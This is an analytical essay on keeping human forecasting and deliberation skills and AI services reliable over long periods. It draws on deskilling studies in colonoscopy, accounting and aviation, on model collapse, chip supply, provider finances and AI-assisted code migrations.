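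Short-range scores are an even weaker guide to judgment over a century. Suppose a treaty has a 2% chance of collapsing each year and a forecaster believes the chance is 1%. On a one-year question, this mistake adds only (0.02 − 0.01)² = 0.0001 to the forecaster's expected Brier score. Detecting the error reliably would take about 3,000 independent questions like this, and people and bots had only 99 questions in common in FutureEval's spring season. Over a century, the treaty has a 13% chance of surviving, but the forecaster would say 37%. On that question, the same mistake adds 0.05, about 500 times as much.

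Better tests necessarily take time. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* could score only the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found the two groups about equally accurate. That result doesn't show which group to believe about the rest of the century. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, had warned that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

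Alexander asked two AI forecasting systems, FutureSearch and Preseen, about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centres. FutureSearch put it at 1% and Preseen at 2.2%. He decided that the question was outside the range where these systems had proved reliable, but admitted that he was rejecting them the first time they challenged his views. He may be right, but a government could use the same excuse to ignore any forecast it disliked.

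### From forecasts to deliberation

De Neufville points out that decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would change it, because a probability alone doesn't tell them what to do. Bright Line Watch, which monitors the health of American democracy, provides some of this information in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). It publishes forecasts by three AI companies, with their systems' written reasons, next to forecasts from experts and the Metaculus community. Readers can see where people and AI systems disagree, and can debate why.

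Deliberation also requires people to compare aims and find something they can all accept. The best-known experiment in using AI to help with this is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in Science in 2024. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought fair discussion could produce agreement.

People in small groups in Britain each wrote down their views on a political question. A language model drafted several statements that the group might accept. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the software combined those rankings to choose one. The members criticised the chosen statement, and the system used their criticisms to write a new version. People preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and group members' views tended to be closer together afterwards.

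That is a modest lead over human mediators, but the system could serve many groups at once. The experiment measured how much people endorsed a statement, not whether the statement was true or the policy wise. Forecasts can eventually be checked against outcomes, but a statement of shared values may never be. The system also needed people to write their opinions first, and its predictions relied on earlier rankings by people.

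Public bodies have tried related tools. In early 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, consulted its residents for about a month on ideas for the area's next 25 years, and software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, helped summarise thousands of proposals and the votes on them. Making such consultations permanent would require an office to keep running them and officials who had to respond to the results. The intelligence prediction market failed in this respect.

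### Training on machine-made text

AI also depends on people for the text that models learn from. As more of what appears online comes from AI, new models increasingly train on the output of older ones. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in Nature in 2024 that doing this repeatedly can cause model collapse, in which each generation misses some rare patterns until the models lose much of the variety in the original data.

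A simple example shows why. Suppose each generation learns a bell curve from n random examples drawn from the previous generation's curve, and measures the spread in the sample without correcting for its size. The expected variance after t generations is

original variance × (1 − 1/n)ᵗ

With 100 examples per generation, half the variance is gone after 69 generations. The events that disappear are the extreme ones, which a society facing rare disasters most needs its forecasters to remember.

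Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that developers can avoid model collapse by keeping the original human text and adding machine-made text to it, instead of throwing the old data away. Errors then stop growing. In a simple statistical model, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its original level, however many generations follow. An institution that wanted to preserve reasoning for centuries should therefore archive human writing as well as model weights. The archive would protect what people already knew, but it would not cover later events.

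Researchers call a related loss among people "knowledge collapse". In a 2024 model by Andrew Peterson, people can either search the whole range of human knowledge at full price or ask a cheaper AI system that mostly returns mainstream views. When AI is 20% cheaper, public beliefs end up 2.3 times further from the truth than when both options cost the same. The model assumes that AI leaves out unusual knowledge, so the effect would be smaller for a system that searched obscure sources well, as Preseen's did in Ethiopia. People in the model can also avoid the loss if they recognise how valuable rare knowledge is.

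AI can now produce new knowledge as well as repeat what is already known. De Neufville changed his mind partly because language models had begun to solve important open problems in mathematics. A computer can check a mathematical answer without evidence from the outside world. But to check a claim about a harvest, a disease outbreak or a disputed election, someone has to gather evidence in person, or build and maintain an instrument that collects it.

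## Whether people lose the skills that AI takes over

Analysts can stand in for a failed AI system only if they can still do its work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why they may not be able to. Designers of industrial plants automated whatever they could and left people to watch the machines and take over when something failed. But watching a machine gives people no practice at its job, so after years of monitoring, a once-expert operator may handle the controls like a beginner. Takeovers also tend to happen in unusual conditions, which require more skill than normal running does. Bainbridge adds that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

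"Deskilling" can mean several kinds of loss, and some take much longer to repair than others. A person's skill can fade through lack of use, though practice may bring it back. A newcomer who arrives after a machine has taken over the work may never learn the skill. Bainbridge described a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack that experience. An organisation can also lose everyone who could teach the skill, so the remaining staff have to learn it from manuals, outsiders or their own mistakes.

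### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence that AI weakens people's skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that detects possible growths during the examination. From then on, doctors did each examination with or without the software, assigned at random by date.

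Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those they did without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The last row of the table, from Healthcare in Europe, covers the colonoscopies they did with AI in the later period.

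| Colonoscopies | Number | Doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

Unaided adenoma detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per patient as before, and found cancer in eight patients, compared with six earlier. Any growths they missed were therefore probably the less dangerous ones.

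The study's main weakness is that more than the software changed between the two periods it compared. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. Zhou adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

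The patients differed too, but one of the differences should have raised detection slightly. The share of women fell from 62% to 55%, and doctors find adenomas more often in men.

Detection in the AI-on row was 25.3%. If the software helps and nothing else had changed, it should have been above the 28.4% in the first row. Heavier workloads could explain the shortfall, since they would affect every colonoscopy. Deskilling could too, if the software made up for only part of the loss. Chance is also possible, because a gap this large would arise about one time in six if the true rates in the two rows were equal.

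UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* presents a gastroenterologist's view that the best doctors' performance declined the most. The study can't support this view because, as Zhou notes, it had too few colonoscopies to analyse doctors individually. Budzyń and two co-authors have written that they designed the study to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs rigorous trials.

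### The Norwegian follow-up

A larger study from Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

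| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Individually, six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same.

The trial makes a lasting loss as large as the Polish one look unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a somewhat smaller one. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of finding a polyp runs from 24% lower to 12% higher. A 24% drop in the odds would lower a detection rate of 28.3% by about 5 percentage points, to about 23%.

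Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI in about half their colonoscopies when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Earlier research had found that doctors move their eyes less across the screen when the software is on. Perhaps the Polish doctors had got used to waiting for a cue, and would have stopped waiting once the cues ended for good. In that case they still had the skill but weren't using it, and recovery would be quick.

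Overall detection rates may also hide poor performance on the rare cases that matter most. In a three-year Japanese study, doctors' unaided detection of adenomas did not decline while they used AI in other colonoscopies. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, points out that doctors working without AI found invasive cancer more than twice as often as those working with it. The letter suggests that the software may draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones.

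Direct evidence is scarce even in medicine, where researchers have discussed deskilling for years. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only the Polish study had measured deskilling directly.

### Skills that people never learn

Before-and-after comparisons can only detect the loss of skills people already had. To find out whether AI keeps people from acquiring a skill, researchers need a trial in which some people learn with AI and others learn without it.

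Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran an experiment for the AI company Anthropic (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026). They asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the tasks only slightly sooner, and the difference could be due to chance.

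How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who asked it to explain ideas scored much better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. However, participants chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have asked more questions. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it shows that people learned less in one session, but not what happens over a career in which they return to the same library many times.

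The data on inexperienced Norwegian doctors cover a longer period but provide weaker evidence. Their first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, and their unaided detection did not clearly improve after adjustment for patient differences. AI may have hindered their learning, but they may also have had little left to learn, since other research found that trainees' detection levels off after about 300 colonoscopies. It is impossible to tell without a comparison group of trainees who never used AI.

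*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Daily AI use rose from 52% to 96%. Participants were confident that their answers to hard mathematical problems were right, but less confident that they could prove it.

The study is useful evidence about confidence, but it doesn't show that anyone lost a skill. Its most striking figures, a fall in accuracy from 95% to 48%, compare easy problems with hard ones and don't measure change over time. It had no group without AI, and most people would do worse on harder problems anyway.

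### The accountants who lost their software

The closest evidence on whether people regain a lost skill comes from an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit whose staff recorded how clients' buildings, vehicles and machines lost value each year. Tax rules and accounting rules treat this loss differently, and the mismatch grows over the years if nobody tracks it. In 2008 the firm adopted software that did the calculations and produced finished tax reports. Seven years later, managers withdrew it because they wanted a single system for all accounting, and the new system couldn't do this job.

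The old software had worked so well that nobody noticed the staff's skills fading. Accountants stopped checking its reports, although they were legally responsible for them. They could ask it to show how it reached its figures but rarely did. The firm had assigned one employee to learn new tax rules and teach them to the others. One accountant recalled tuning out during this training, since the software would apply the new rules anyway. The employee who gave the training left soon after the firm withdrew the software.

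Some months later, the tax agency and clients began asking about figures that didn't match. The old software had been making an adjustment that the accountants didn't know was necessary, and nobody had made it since. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues report in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) that the accountants had struggled to say what the new system should include. Someone had left out the missing function as a "luxury feature".

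The firm hired consultants from the software's maker to trace the errors. Accountants studied the tax rules and worked backwards from old reports to see how the software had reached its results. They solved example cases together and wrote manuals for future staff. Managers also sent them on outside courses, which were now compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the withdrawal, their skills were clearly improving.

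The ability did return, but it helped a lot that the software's maker was still in business, the old reports were still readable, and the head of the unit knew the work well. If every firm in the country had relied on the same software and its maker had closed, there might have been nobody to hire.

The researchers interviewed 16 people but did not test anyone's skills, so "improving" is the judgment of the people involved. According to the 2018 paper, only three employees had used both systems. One of them had never done this work by hand before the old software arrived, so she was learning it for the first time.

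In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) calls what the firm was left with "capability debris", meaning the loss of human judgment and expertise that remains after an organisation removes an AI system. Frimpong warns that organisations tend to assume people's abilities will return by themselves. The paper has no new data and cites the accounting case on this point. Frimpong also discusses a hiring tool that Amazon developed and then abandoned, but found no public evidence of how it had affected recruiters' judgment.

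### Whether forecasters would lose theirs

None of these studies measured forecasting or deliberation, so the case that AI would erode those skills rests on analogy. A direct test would score people's unaided forecasts before and after a long period of working with AI, and compare them with those of people who never used it.

A study of airline pilots suggests that skills of judgment may be more fragile than physical ones. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots said they rarely practised flying by hand, but they could still do it well. They had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots who stayed mentally engaged while the automation flew seemed to keep these skills better. Forecasting is more like navigating than like flying by hand, so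 this evidence bears on whether forecasters would lose their skills to AI.

Bainbridge argues that operators can devise a new strategy for an unusual situation only if they understand the process well, and that they develop this understanding by using what they know and seeing the results. Forecasters already wait months or years for results. If an office submits the AI's number, the eventual score measures the AI's accuracy, and the analyst learns little about their own judgment.

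But some of what forecasters know is easy to write down and teach, as ACE's one-hour class showed. An office that had lost its forecasting habits could probably relearn that part in an afternoon. What experienced forecasters have learned from hundreds of their own mistakes would take much longer to replace.

Skilled people also need to know the current state of the work. Bainbridge noted that operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An analyst who suddenly inherited 200 open questions from an AI system might need weeks to catch up, even if their skills were intact.

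A forecasting office would also struggle to notice a decline. Suppose its staff's average Brier score without AI worsened from 0.15 to 0.18, and scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of 0.2. The office would need about 700 questions from before the decline and 700 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. ACE asked about 100 questions a year, and at that rate each set would take about seven years to collect. Doctors can make such a comparison much faster, since the 19 doctors in Poland did more than 2,000 colonoscopies in about six months.

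A loss of skill in deliberation would be harder even to define. Officials who let an AI system draft every compromise would get less practice at hearing objections and finding words that both sides can accept. No score like the Brier score exists for this skill, so it could decline for years without anyone being able to show it.

### When a lost skill matters

People can lose many skills without much harm. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the example of drivers who have forgotten how to change gear because their cars do it for them. If an AI system forecasts as well as the best human forecasters and is always available, a ministry might reasonably spend its training budget on something else. The accountants' manager partly agreed with this reasoning, since profit margins in the business were so thin that he considered automation "the way to go".

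How strong this reply is depends on how long the AI might be unavailable. After a failure, an office can forecast again as soon as either the AI returns or its staff are ready. The table shows how long the office would be unable to forecast, assuming that staff who are out of practice need two years to recover and that an office with no teachers left needs 20.

| AI is gone for | Staff in practice | Rusty staff | No teachers left |
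|---|---|---|---|
| One week | No gap | One week | One week |
| Five years | No gap | Two years | Five years |
| Permanently | No gap | Two years | 20 years |

In a short outage, lost skill delays work by at most a week. In a permanent one, having teachers shortens the recovery from 20 years to two. The two-year figure roughly matches the accounting firm's experience, but the 20-year figure is a guess. Even so, the pattern suggests that an office worried about long outages should protect its teachers first, because a few people who can still do the work and explain it may be more useful than a large staff who are all slightly out of practice.

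People also need skill while the machine is running, because someone has to notice when it goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that if an organisation installs a computer because human judgment isn't good enough, its staff can't reliably tell which of the computer's decisions to accept. They can still catch some errors, such as a forecast that ignores yesterday's election result, but only if they know the subject. The accountants were lucky that their software was right, because they would probably have sent any mistakes it made straight to the tax agency.

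*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the same reasoning to people who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. Supervisors who face a long series of approval requests stop reading them closely, and they lose the expertise they would need to spot an error. This is a position paper that draws on earlier research, but it identifies a problem for any plan that relies mainly on human review to guard against a faulty AI system.

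### Practice without AI

The obvious remedy is to have people do the work themselves from time to time. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. Some operators may be glad to do it. At one automated plant, managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual.

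In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose scheduled periods with the AI off and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. They don't regard every decline in skill as harmful, since a doctor who puts less effort into spotting growths may put more into judging which ones matter. They see a danger when a hospital doesn't preserve the skills it would need if the AI failed or misled its doctors.

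Some evidence from aviation suggests that regular practice helps people keep their skills. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less accurate than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. However, the researchers didn't assign pilots to routes at random, so this is weaker evidence than a trial of required practice would be.

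In the Polish study, doctors did 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies (47%) without the AI software after it was introduced. If the decline was real and AI caused it, doing almost half their colonoscopies unaided didn't prevent it. Ordinary work with the AI switched off may not be enough to maintain a skill, and people may also need feedback on what they missed.

Forecasters can practise without AI more safely than doctors can. A doctor who turns the AI off may miss a growth in a real patient, but an analyst can write down a forecast before looking at the AI's, and the office can still send the better one to the minister. This takes only the analyst's time. The office can also use the recorded forecasts to check whether the analyst still adds anything.

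*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) describes a philosophical argument for deferring completely to AI when it is reliably more accurate than its user, because mixing in the user's own reasons will only make the result worse. Lange prefers to treat the AI's answer as one strong reason among others, partly because this keeps people's expertise in use. An office can partly answer the argument by having its analysts reach their own conclusions and then weighting those conclusions according to the evidence. This keeps the analysts thinking without requiring the office to accept a less accurate forecast.

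Old questions could serve as a simulator. A trainer could give analysts the news as it stood on some past date, ask for forecasts, and reveal the outcomes within hours, where analysts would normally wait months. The events would have to be obscure enough that nobody remembered how they ended. But as Bainbridge warned about simulators, trainers can't simulate a failure that nobody has imagined, so they have to teach general strategies as well as responses to known cases.

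The accounting firm's experience suggests that practice also has to be compulsory. The firm had a training programme all along, but most staff could skip it, and nobody tested what they had learned. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that good results made managers complacent too, because they saw no business reason to enforce training while the software was working. Managers at a forecasting office would be tempted, every year that its AI did well, to let staff skip practice.

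## What it takes to keep an AI system running

The more often the AI stops working, the more often analysts need their unaided skills. Exact copying can protect a model's weights indefinitely, but the machines that run the model wear out, and the companies that own those machines can fail.

### Storing a model and running it

Storing a model takes only a disk. Running it takes processors with enough fast memory to hold the weights, because a language model uses them again for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it reads or writes. For a model with P weights, stored at b bytes each,

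memory needed ≈ P × b, and operations per token ≈ 2P

A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each fills 140 gigabytes. A few dollars' worth of disk can store that much. Running the model takes at least two data-centre GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and these cost tens of thousands of dollars. If a forecast involves a million tokens, it also takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, and somebody has to pay for the electricity every time. (Some large models use only part of their weights for each token, which saves operations but not memory.)

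Running a model also depends on equipment and people outside the computer. The figures below are typical, and sites vary a good deal.

| Need | Typical life | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Processors and servers | 5–6 years | Weeks to months, if factories are producing them |
| Large power transformers | 30–40 years | About 2½ years |
| Cooling plant | 15–25 years | Months to a year |
| Undersea network cables | 25 years | Weeks to repair, years to lay a new one |
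| Operating software | 5–10 years of security fixes | Weeks to months |
| Staff | About 4 years in a job | Months to hire, longer to train |
| Money | Often one year's budget | Depends on customers, investors or a vote |

The estimates of how long servers last come from company accounts, and they differ. From January 2025, Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing so fast, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a power transformer at 128 weeks in mid-2025. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that American employees had been with their current employer for a median of 3.9 years in January 2024. The figures for cooling and cables are engineers' rules of thumb.

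Owners often replace working servers because newer ones do more computation per unit of electricity. A foundation that only wanted to keep one model running could use its servers for longer. But software support for old chips eventually ends. In 2025 Nvidia released a version of CUDA, the software that most AI programs use to control its GPUs, that dropped several older generations of chips, including one introduced in 2017.

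### A few chip-makers

Most of these needs have many suppliers, but advanced chips have very few. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (Boston Consulting Group and Semiconductor Industry Association, 2021) found that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced processors. Most of that capacity belongs to TSMC. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on such chips, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory used with them. New factories are slow to build. TSMC announced one in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024.

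An earthquake or a war in Taiwan could therefore cut the supply of new chips for years. Chips already in use would keep running, and Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs can be used to estimate roughly how long they might last. Faulty GPUs and their memory interrupted that work 220 times in 54 days, which is equivalent to about 9% of the GPUs per year. If 9% of the remaining GPUs failed for good each year and nobody could replace them, about half would still work after seven years and 15% after twenty. Some of Meta's faults were probably repairable, which makes these estimates too low, but old chips may fail faster than new ones.

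Even 15% of today's chips could run many forecasting systems. A long halt in production would badly hurt companies that serve hundreds of millions of people, but a government could keep a few essential systems running by taking chips from less important uses. The concentration of chip production is therefore a much greater threat to cheap, widespread AI than to the survival of one well-protected system.

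### Two outages in 2025

On 10 June 2025, ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers had high error rates for more than ten hours. OpenAI traced the problem to a routine operating-system update that had cut many of its GPU servers off from the network. The model's weights were intact and the processors worked, but users couldn't reach them.

On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and carries much of their traffic, blocked access to both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A change to database permissions had doubled the size of a file used by Cloudflare's bot-detection software, which then crashed. The worst of the disruption lasted about three hours, and Cloudflare needed nearly six to restore everything. A ministry that kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT might have lost both at once, even though competing companies make them.

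Together these outages lasted about 16 hours, or 0.2% of a year. A forecasting office could easily wait that long. The outages matter more because their causes were shared across models, so a longer failure in the same places would also disable a backup that used a different model.

### Twenty migrations in a century

A system that lasts for a century will outlive its hardware many times. If the operator replaces the hardware every five years, that means 20 migrations. Engineers have to get the software working with new processors and drivers, perhaps convert the weights to a new number format, and check that the system still gives the answers it should. If each migration succeeds independently with probability p, and hardware lasts L years, the chance of surviving T years is

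p^(T/L)

| Chance that each migration succeeds | Survives a century (20 migrations) | Survives a thousand years (200 migrations) |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 67% | 2% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.96% | 99% | 92% |

These success rates are illustrative, but the last row is more realistic than it looks. If the operator keeps the old machines running until the new ones have passed their tests, it can retry a failed migration. If each of two independent attempts has a 98% chance of success, the chance that both fail is 0.02², or 0.04%, which gives the 99.96% in the table. This protection works only if somebody notices the failure. A migration that slightly damaged the system's judgment might pass its tests, and the operator would then throw the old machines away.

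Some software has already survived this many changes of hardware. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2016 that the Individual Master File, the tax agency's main record of taxpayers' accounts, was about 56 years old and still in use. At one hardware change every five years, it would have been migrated 11 times. However, it is a well-known case of software that lasted, and nobody keeps a list of the programs from 1960 that have disappeared.

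### The finances of providers

A new owner with different plans may be a greater danger to an AI system than a failed migration. A 2% chance of a migration failing every five years is about 0.4% a year. Listed companies have a half-life of about 10 years, so nearly 7% disappear each year. Only about 8% of those disappearances are bankruptcies or liquidations, so a company's yearly risk of outright failure is near 0.5%, similar to the migration risk. The risk of getting a new owner with different plans is several times higher.

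Those rates come from companies in general, and AI providers have unusual finances. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its adjusted operating costs were about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. According to the Chinese financial site 金融界, in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), the loss excludes another $2.6 billion in shares and options for staff, and an operating loss is not the same as cash spent.

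OpenAI's revenue had risen by 49% since the second quarter, and its adjusted costs by 24%. If both kept growing at those rates, revenue would catch up with costs in about four more quarters. But Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue had hardly changed in two months, although the company said it was growing rapidly.

OpenAI depends on investors until its revenue covers its costs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off a stock-market listing until 2027. At that valuation, selling 1% of the company would bring in $12.5 billion, enough to cover the third-quarter loss. If the valuation fell by 90%, OpenAI would have to sell almost 9% of itself to cover the same loss. Its survival therefore depends partly on investors' mood, which can change much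 faster than its technology.

The PHLX index of chip companies' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. A fall in share prices makes it harder to raise money for new processors, and it can affect every AI company at the same time, though it doesn't stop existing processors from working.

Anthropic lost much less than OpenAI in the same quarter. Dina gives its revenue as $16.96 billion and its operating loss as $567 million. The two companies count sales through partners differently, so their revenues aren't directly comparable. If OpenAI failed, its customers could probably switch to another provider.

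The large technology companies that own most of the data centres have also made very long commitments. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), cites Bloomberg's count of more than $3 trillion in future spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. About $1.3 trillion is for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases. Alphabet's share exceeds $1 trillion, almost eight times its figure a year earlier. Meta's exceeds $800 billion, nearly half of it for data-centre leases that have not yet begun, some with payments spread over 30 years. The total includes some spending unrelated to data centres, such as content licences and Meta's consumer devices.

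These commitments make the companies less able to cut costs if demand falls. Alphabet and Meta, both very profitable, are already spending more cash than their businesses bring in, and Oracle doesn't expect to stop doing so until 2028. But a building with a 30-year lease and a power connection will still be there after a crash, and its owner will want a tenant. When the network operator Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, its undersea cables kept carrying traffic, and other companies later bought into the business. The comparison holds less well for chips, because a cable lasts about 25 years and a processor perhaps five.

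### What would survive a provider's failure

An AI service can end even when another company buys most of the business behind it. In February 2025, HP agreed to pay $116 million for the software platform and patents of Humane, which sold a wearable AI assistant called the AI Pin. HP also took on many of Humane's staff. Humane told customers that their pins would stop working at the end of the month, ten days after the announcement.

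A forecasting office that relied on a failed provider would be in a similar position. If it had kept its scaffold, saved forecasts and accuracy records on its own machines, it would still have them. The provider's weights would probably survive too, because creditors could sell them, but the office would have no right to them. The buyer might keep the model running, use it only internally or abandon it. A promise to preserve old weights would not oblige anyone to pay for running them. The engineers who knew how to serve the model efficiently would find other jobs within months.

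The office could move its scaffold to another provider's model, perhaps in a few days. Forecasts would then resume, but they would come from a system with a different track record and different faults.

### Running a model without its provider

Open-weight models don't depend on a single company. If a university, a ministry and three commercial hosts all run the same model, one of the hosts can go bankrupt without ending the service. The model can also stay in use after its developer closes, though somebody else then has to repair and improve it. Open weights don't protect against a shortage of chips or electricity.

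A good AI forecaster doesn't seem to need expensive hardware or its own data centre. Lightning Rod (2026), which sells AI forecasting models, reports that its small model Foresight-v3 ranked fourth on ForecastBench in July 2026, with an overall score of 67.7 against 69.3 for the superforecasters. The model runs on a single GPU, and customers can run it privately in their own cloud. The comparison has the same weakness as other ForecastBench results, because the superforecasts date from 2024.

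An AI system that runs on one processor is much easier to keep running for a long time. A GPU that draws 700 watts all year uses about 6,100 kilowatt-hours, which costs roughly $900 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. An office could afford a second machine in another city, a generator and spare GPUs. It could also use older chips, which more factories can make.

However, a customer that runs a model privately, without open weights, may still need the vendor's permission to keep using it. An office could ask for an escrow agreement, in which a third party holds the weights and software and releases them if the vendor fails. Companies have long used such agreements for ordinary software. The office would also need its own supply of news and data, since forecasts soon get worse without current facts.

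### AI that maintains software

AI may also make upkeep much cheaper. The two best-documented examples are rewrites from 2026. Both resemble a migration because engineers had to move a large program to a new language without changing what it did.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a similar change to the software that runs GitHub's Copilot coding agent. The Copilot figures below come from *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) and *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026).

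| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of old code | More than 800,000 lines of new code |
| Time | 11 days | About 14½ weeks |
| AI bill | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Engineer's estimate without AI | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for one or two years |
| Human work | One engineer monitoring for most of the 11 days | About three weeks of one engineer's time, plus teammates' work |

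Both projects needed careful human supervision. Sumner spent three hours working out translation rules with Claude before it wrote any code, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. When he started on the rest, the copies of Claude began undoing one another's work, and he had to change their instructions. At the peak, about 64 copies worked at once. For each copy that wrote code, at least two others looked for mistakes, seeing only the changes and not the writer's reasoning. When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the process that produced the code instead of correcting the code by hand.

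He accepted the new version only after it had passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. Even so, 19 faults turned up later, and the team fixed them all. One came from a line that checked for an error and also added a file to a list. Zig ran that line in every version of the program, but Rust left it out of the version users received, so the file was never added. The fault did not appear in the version developers used for testing. A migrated forecasting system could have a similar hidden fault.

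Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has an interest in the story. But outsiders can check the result. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found signs that it was already using the new version.

GitHub was more cautious, rewriting its Copilot runtime in Rust one component at a time. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the company made 128 separate sets of changes, with automated tests and human review, while it kept releasing new versions. Jovanović points out that teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other software, although GitHub's publicity credited "just one engineer and a team of agents". He also notes that no person read all 800,000 lines.

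Such projects may soon be routine. Anthropic reports that individual developers there migrated ten code packages in a month. One developer converted a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend, using hundreds of agents and a final check that the old and new versions matched. Mitchell Hashimoto, a programmer whom Willison quotes, concluded from Bun's example that projects can now change programming languages more easily than they once could.

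Older systems may be much harder to modernise. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, van Deursen calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a program of several million lines in months. Bun's half a million lines took only 11 days, but Bun had an exceptionally thorough set of tests, which many government systems lack. AI agents also tend to miss an old system's hidden behaviour, according to Engineer's Codex. Staff at the accounting firm that lost its software similarly did not know about one of the adjustments the software made.

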